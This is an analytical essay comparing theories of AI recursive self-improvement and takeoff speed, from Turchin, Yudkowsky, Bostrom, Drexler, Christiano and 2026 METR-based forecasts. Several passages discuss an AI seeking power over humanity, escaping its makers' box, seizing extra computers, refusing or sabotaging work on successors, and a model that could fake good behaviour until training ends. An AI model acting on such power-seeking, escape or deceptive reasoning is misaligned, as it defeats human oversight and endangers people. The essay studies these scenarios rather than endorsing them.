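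When Salib posted a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, several readers replied that an AI could improve itself without building a successor, for example by acquiring a better model of the world, running more copies of itself, using faster processors or training narrow AIs as helpers. Salib agreed that some of these changes carry less risk, but thought them less likely to transform an AI's capabilities. Turchin guesses that far more of the possible gain comes from learning and hardware than from rewriting code, which supports the readers' view. Salib also acknowledges that people could push AI beyond human level themselves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that AI companies increasingly talk of using AI to design and build its successors. An AI's reluctance would then slow progress only if it could refuse or sabotage the work.

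There is some evidence that current models can think about how training affects later versions. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report by the safety organization Apollo Research, describes a language model that occasionally did this in test scenarios that did not mention training or future models. For example, GLM-5.3 sometimes considers that a bad action now could earn a reward and make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of the model's efforts during training to work out how to earn rewards.

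This is close to the first of Salib's three abilities, but the report does not describe a model declining to improve itself. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could help a model keep bad goals by behaving well until training is over. Such reasoning could also weaken Salib's argument, because an AI that can steer its own training to preserve its goals has less reason to avoid becoming more capable.

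### When the risk is worth taking

Turchin gives a rule for when an AI trying to gain power over humanity would skip recursive self-improvement. Let p1 be its chance of success without self-improvement, p2 its chance of success after extensive recursive self-improvement, and p3 its chance of surviving the process. An AI that cares only about its overall chance of success skips recursive self-improvement if p1 is greater than p2 × p3.

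Suppose an AI has a 0.3 chance of succeeding without recursion and a 0.8 chance if it survives recursion, but only a 0.3 chance of surviving. Recursion then gives it a 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 chance of success, so it does better without it. If a threat, such as a rival AI, cuts its chance without recursion to 0.1, recursion becomes the better choice. A survival chance of 0.3 is not especially pessimistic for a long process, since an AI with an 89 per cent chance of surviving each radical change has about a 0.3 chance of surviving ten in a row. For the AI, surviving should also include keeping its goal, since a successor with a different goal would be a failure.

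The rule compares only extensive recursion with no self-improvement. An AI could also make a few safer changes. If these gave it a 0.5 chance of success and a 0.9 chance of survival, the product would be 0.45, which is higher than the product for either option in the example.

### Evolutionary and revolutionary change

Turchin allows for such a middle course by distinguishing two styles of self-improvement. In *evolutionary change*, an AI improves gradually through learning, more hardware, better modules and new subprograms, while its core stays intact. In *revolutionary change*, it replaces its architecture, goal system or master algorithm, which requires it to stop and restart or hand over to a new program. Each revolution makes new evolutionary improvements possible, so the two can alternate.

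Turchin writes that revolutions produce most of the gains, which conflicts with his guesses that learning produces far larger ones. The number of worthwhile revolutions may also be limited. If a best possible architecture exists, AIs that have reached it will differ only in their knowledge and resources.

The improvements an AI can make depend on its situation. Turchin divides its development into stages. The AI is young in the first three stages below and mature in the last two.

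| Stage | Situation | Main improvements available |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI | Beginning to improve itself, probably with its makers' help | Debugging, new subprograms, better subgoals |
| Boxed AI | Working against its makers but still confined | Learning from the data it has, new rules about rules |
| Runaway AI | Outside its makers' control but without much power | More machines, special-purpose chips, experiments, a new core |
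| Singleton AI | In control of the Earth | New types of components, hardware on a very large scale |
| Galactic AI | Spreading beyond the Earth | Still more hardware |

The draft is not fully consistent about these stages. Its table of guesses lists a thousandfold gain from additional AIs at the boxed stage, but the text says a boxed AI would have difficulty copying itself. A boxed AI would also lack new hardware and might be unable to rewrite its code.

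Turchin's claims about time pressure are in more serious tension. He writes that a young AI will be more interested in revolutions because it urgently needs an advantage over its makers and other AIs, but also that an AI very short of time will postpone revolutions because they take too long to prepare and test. In his conclusion, he writes that an AI would choose aggressive revolutionary changes only under the risk of termination.

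His rule helps reconcile these statements. A threat lowers p1, which makes recursion more attractive. A short deadline lowers p3, because the AI has to skip tests. In the earlier example, the threat left the AI with a 0.1 chance without recursion and 0.24 with it. If haste also cut its chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.1, its chance with recursion would fall to 0.08, and the AI would again do better without it. Revolutions therefore make most sense when the danger is serious but not immediate.

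### Quick gains first, slower ones later

Turchin's account implies a takeoff that starts quickly and then slows. The first human-level AI could make easy improvements at several levels with little risk to itself. These would run out, perhaps after the 10- to 1,000-fold gain that he guesses for a boxed AI. To go further, it would need chips that take at least a month to make, experiments that run at the speed of the outside world, or revolutions that require long tests and carry a real chance of failure. He expects many young AIs to fail during a chain of revolutions. An AI that had already won control would have no rival to hurry it and could improve slowly and safely.

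*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an independent reason to expect this pattern. An improvement cycle can take seconds if an AI redesigns the software around a model, months if it designs a better way to train one, and decades if it develops a new generation of chipmaking machines. The fastest cycles affect only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed.

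However, slower self-improvement may still be fast by human standards. The paper points out that AI research running at ten times human speed would produce a decade of progress every year. People can also remove some obstacles. When a company trains a new model to replace an old one, it carries out something like a revolution on the AI's behalf. The old model does not have to edit itself or decide whether to hand over control, and the company pays for the tests.

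Turchin thinks an AI might already be a serious adversary after the early gains of the first, bounded phase, so that phase could be dangerous in itself. Slow progress later would then protect people less than it seems to.

### One AI or several

The speed of takeoff also affects whether one AI or several will reach great power. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams that each succeed at a random moment within the same year. They put the median time between the first and second success at around eight hours, but on those assumptions the median is about 6 hours and the mean about 8.8. They concede that most of their 1,000 or so AI teams work on narrow systems, and with only ten teams the mean gap would be about 33 days.

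Real projects may finish closer together than they would by chance, because teams learn from each other. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed for telephone patents within about two hours of each other in 1876. A team that hears of a rival's success might start its own AI on self-improvement before it is ready.

An 8.8-hour lead matters more the faster the leading AI improves. If that AI doubles its power every hour, it will be more than 400 times as powerful as it was at the start by the time the second one begins. If it doubles its power every week, it will be only about 4 per cent more powerful. Whether the lead then grows depends on whether improvement gets easier or harder. Turchin and Denkenberger report that Bostrom expects the leader to pull away, while Yampolskiy's arguments for diminishing returns suggest that the second AI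 would catch up.

Turchin also raises the possibility that a population of AIs would outgrow any single AI. He borrows a model from the study of history and biological evolution in which a population's growth rate is proportional to the square of its size. In continuous time, the modeled population reaches infinity in a finite time, so it overtakes any exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this no longer happens in finite time if the same growth occurs in cycles of fixed length. The population would still grow faster than exponentially, so it would still overtake the single, exponentially growing AI in Turchin's comparison. Whether the model fits AI is an open question.

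Several AIs could help test one another, since different designs fail in different ways and each might find the others' errors. But they could also be rivals. A rival lowers an AI's chance of succeeding without improving itself, which by Turchin's rule makes risky self-improvement more attractive. Obstacles that slow the first AI could therefore give others time to catch up, and the competition could push all of them to take risks that a lone AI would have avoided.

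## How does the account differ from Yudkowsky's, Bostrom's and later ones?

Turchin wrote partly in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had both argued that an AI could improve rapidly once it passed a threshold. All three think AI can far exceed human ability and that this would be dangerous. They disagree about what drives the improvement and how smoothly it proceeds.

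### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. A splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The outcome depends on k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. For self-improvement, k is the average number of further improvements each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.99, a single improvement leads to about 100 in all before the process dies out. If k is 1.01, the thousandth round alone contains about 20,000. A small change to an AI could therefore have a very large effect if it moved k from just below 1 to just above it.

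Later that year Yudkowsky debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In his posts, Yudkowsky divided the work of a mind into five levels.

| Level | In people |
|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which designed the brain |
| Cognitive | The thinking that the brain does |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out, such as the scientific method |
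| Knowledge | What people have found out, such as how gravity works |
| Object | The problem at hand, such as designing a bridge |

Turchin lists parts of an AI, while Yudkowsky ranks his levels by which one shapes the next. Human discoveries can lead to other discoveries and better research methods, but they do not redesign the brain. Yudkowsky thinks that roughly constant natural selection improved our ancestors' brains at a linear or accelerating pace, and that roughly constant brains then made knowledge grow exponentially or faster. If an AI's object-level problem is the design of its own thinking, the lowest level feeds back into the highest, so every gain in ability also makes the AI a better designer of itself.

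Yudkowsky compares recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the returns on a bond. The returns grow linearly (y = mt) without reinvestment and exponentially (dy/dt = my) with it. He argues that if a whole chain of such relationships feeds back into itself, improvement should either peter out quickly or explode. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considers very unlikely.

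There are more possibilities between stopping and exploding than he suggests. If the rate of improvement is the square root of capability (dy/dt = √y), capability grows with the square of time, so it neither stops nor explodes. Any power of y between 0 and 1 gives growth of this kind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes another possibility, growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. The chain reaction seems to have only two outcomes because k stays the same from one round to the next.

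Yudkowsky relies on extra hardware as well as recursion. He imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more machines. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement would also run on all the new machines. Yudkowsky compares this to adding uranium to a pile until it becomes critical. Turchin counts extra hardware as a gain that does not need recursion, but in Yudkowsky's example the extra hardware sets off the recursion.

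### Can a measure multiply?

Turchin objects that neutrons exist physically and can produce more neutrons, whereas intelligence is only a measure, and a measure "cannot increase itself". This is true but only slightly weakens Yudkowsky's argument, which needs only the assumption that a more capable AI is faster or better at making improvements. Productivity is also only a measure, yet a company that makes machine tools can use its better tools to make the next ones. Turchin concludes only that recursion may be slower than a chain reaction, because the AI must test each new version. That is a separate objection, which would apply even if intelligence existed physically.

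One weakness of the comparison is that improvements, unlike neutrons, differ in size and difficulty. Because all neutrons are alike, k stays nearly constant as long as there is plenty of uranium. An AI will probably make the easy improvements first, so its k could fall. If k began at 1.5 and soon fell to 0.5, the AI would improve quickly for a while and then stop.

How soon k falls depends on how quickly returns diminish, and Turchin and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions about this from chess. Turchin infers from chess programs that returns do diminish. Yudkowsky cites a commenter's remark that people seem to rise in the chess rankings in proportion to the time they study, while a search program needs exponentially more time for the same rise. His explanation is that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through moves, whereas Kasparov had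 learned the regularities of the game. If so, diminishing returns are a weakness of crude methods, and a cleverer AI could avoid them.

The remark about human players was informal, and later experiments give it little support. Jones's Hex networks also learned regularities, but their Elo rose only with the logarithm of training compute.

### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described takeoff with a fraction:

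Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that people or the AI put into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is the system's resistance to that effort. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom expects optimization power to rise in two stages. First, an AI near human level attracts more interest and investment. Then it reaches the *crossover*, the point beyond which its own work contributes more to its improvement than people's work does. After that, each gain in its intelligence also adds to optimization power.

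Bostrom also thinks recalcitrance could be low, because a project can buy more hardware and an AI that understands text can quickly read what people have written. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. He considers a moderate or fast takeoff likely but does not rule out a slow one.

*Superintelligence 6* raises a good objection to the hardware and reading examples. Developers can buy more machines and train on the internet without a human-level AI, so they will probably have used up these gains by the time they build one. The objection also applies to Turchin, who assigns a millionfold gain to passive learning by a young AI. Developers now train language models on much of the internet before anyone asks the models to improve themselves.

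The guide also illustrates how far an ordinary project is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spend about 0.5 per cent of their working time searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its work time, so it makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback becomes strong only when a company's product does a large share of the company's own work.

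### Flattening returns in Bostrom's terms

Turchin did not put his account into Bostrom's formula, but a simple reconstruction is possible. Let E be the total effort spent on one level so far, and let capability be I = ln E, so that returns flatten as he assumes. Suppose the AI supplies all the effort, at a rate proportional to its capability: dE/dt = cI, where c is a constant. Since dI/dE = 1/E = e^(−I), capability grows at the rate

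dI/dt = cI·e^(−I)

Optimization power is then cI, and recalcitrance is e^I. A more capable AI puts in proportionally more effort, but further gains become exponentially harder. Progress is fastest at I = 1 and slows from then on, even though the improvement is fully recursive. If 1/c is the unit of time, the AI takes about 3 units to go from a capability of 1 to 2, and about 3,600 units to go from 10 to 11.

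The result is very different if the AI has several levels whose gains multiply. Suppose it divides its effort equally among n levels of this kind, and its overall capability is the product of its capabilities on each. Progress now speeds up until each level reaches 2n − 1. With six levels, each reaches 11 at that point, so overall capability is 11⁶, or about 1.8 million. An AI that starts at 1 on every level gets there in about 5 units of time, while the AI with a single level only reaches about 2.5 in the same time.

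The case for large gains therefore depends on having many levels, with or without recursion. The reconstruction also suggests that flattening returns alone do not make recursion slow, so Turchin's argument has to depend largely on testing and the other obstacles. But the reconstruction assumes that the levels are independent, and it allows each one to keep growing past the single doubling in his billionfold estimate. If every level stopped at a doubling, six levels could yield at most a 64-fold gain.

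### Where the three disagree

Turchin thinks a mild superintelligence needs no recursion. The contrast with Yudkowsky is limited, because Yudkowsky calls recursion the biggest factor in a sudden takeoff but far from the only one. He points out that human intelligence was a break with the past even though people never redesigned their brains. Bostrom thinks extra human effort can drive the early part of takeoff, and recursion takes over after the crossover.

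The accounts differ more over the leader's advantage. In Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's accounts, a small lead can grow into a large one, but the flattening returns in Turchin's would let the follower catch up.

This also bears on whether one AI or several will end up with great power. Yudkowsky expects a single large mind to do better than a group. He writes that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not equivalent to one scientist who has read and connected all their papers. Turchin gives more weight to groups, though his stages of development include one in which a single AI controls the Earth. Yudkowsky's comparison depends partly on people exchanging ideas slowly, in words, and copies of an AI need not have that limit.

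Hanson sided with the wider community over the single team. In the debate he gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed hypertext and the computer mouse in the 1960s as tools for building better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never pulled ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools require thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's process was not recursive enough, because better tools did not change their users' brains.

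### Automated research

Later writers mostly described AI that does research rather than AI that rewrites itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that self-transforming agents have no natural role in AI development, because developers can automate research one task at a time with many specialized systems. The technology can then improve recursively without any system changing itself. In his account, no AI faces a threat from a child AI, because developers decide which systems to build and replace. Drexler's argument shows that self-transforming agents are unnecessary, but developers might still build them if they proved cheaper or faster.

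The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also expects automation to be gradual. AI would take over some parts of research while people still added value in others, so progress would accelerate over years instead of jumping at a threshold. He thinks k passes 1 well before takeoff, when improvement is still slow compared with human research. Firms could share improvements, much as they share research now. He predicted that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields.

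The 2026 LessWrong post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes *easy* from *hard* recursive self-improvement, which captures much of this change. In the easy kind, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In the hard kind, an AI changes its own design while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. The post gives the example of a language model that swaps one type of internal component for another without losing anything it has learned, and suggests that this may be impossible for neural networks.

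Yudkowsky's account mainly concerns the hard kind, while Drexler's and Christiano's mainly concern the easy kind. Turchin's covers both, since he includes self-improving companies as well as AIs that rewrite their core. The post claims that the hard kind carries no risk of misalignment because the AI creates no successor. That follows only because the definition requires the AI to keep its goals. In practice, the AI would have to check that it had kept them, which is the same problem a parent AI faces with its child. One commenter also objects that the two kinds lie on a continuum, since AI already writes much of the code used to improve AI.

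Davidson and colleagues divide automated research and production into three feedback loops. The table sets them beside the levels they most resemble.

| Feedback loop | Closest of Turchin's levels | Main delay | Rough chance that the loop alone would make progress accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Learning and code | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Faster processors, special-purpose chips, new components | Many months to adapt factories and make chips | 65% |
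| Chip production | More machines | Years to build factories | 80% |

Nothing in these loops corresponds to goals, or to outside resources other than energy and materials. The loops also describe a whole industry, so a boxed AI could not run the later ones by itself.

Progress accelerates in Davidson and colleagues' model if doubling the input to a loop more than doubles its output. For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In the reconstruction above, an AI with a capability of 10 on one level gets only about a tenth of a doubling in capability from doubling its total effort. The historical evidence they use therefore suggests much better returns than a logarithm would give, although progress would still slow down at the lower end of the range.

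Turchin expects progress to slow after the first quick gains, whereas Davidson and colleagues think the slower loops are more likely to accelerate once AI and robots can run them. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three loops. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

### Evidence from one laboratory

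In late 2026, the evaluation organization METR published the most direct evidence so far on automated AI research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on models, computing power and staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

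Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. That is close to 2^0.8, which credits AI with four-fifths of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. They stress that speeding up all progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was below 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model.

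The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Even so, the findings fit Christiano's gradual automation and Turchin's self-improving company better than they fit a single AI that suddenly takes off by rewriting itself, because people and AI share the work and progress sped up before AI could replace the researchers. Bostrom's crossover also helps interpret the 1.7-fold speed-up. If AI's contribution simply adds to people's, AI supplies 0.7 out of 1.7, or about 41 per cent, of current progress. Crossover would come at a speed-up of 2, when AI would supply half of progress.

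Gradual automation need not lead to a slow takeoff. Lifland and colleagues now expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather do research with it alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano has also come to expect very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. In Bostrom's classification, these forecasts describe a moderate takeoff.

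The evidence is less favourable to Turchin's expectation that returns soon flatten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where a new version is quickest to test. Turchin considers testing the most time-consuming obstacle, and it would be least visible on those tasks.
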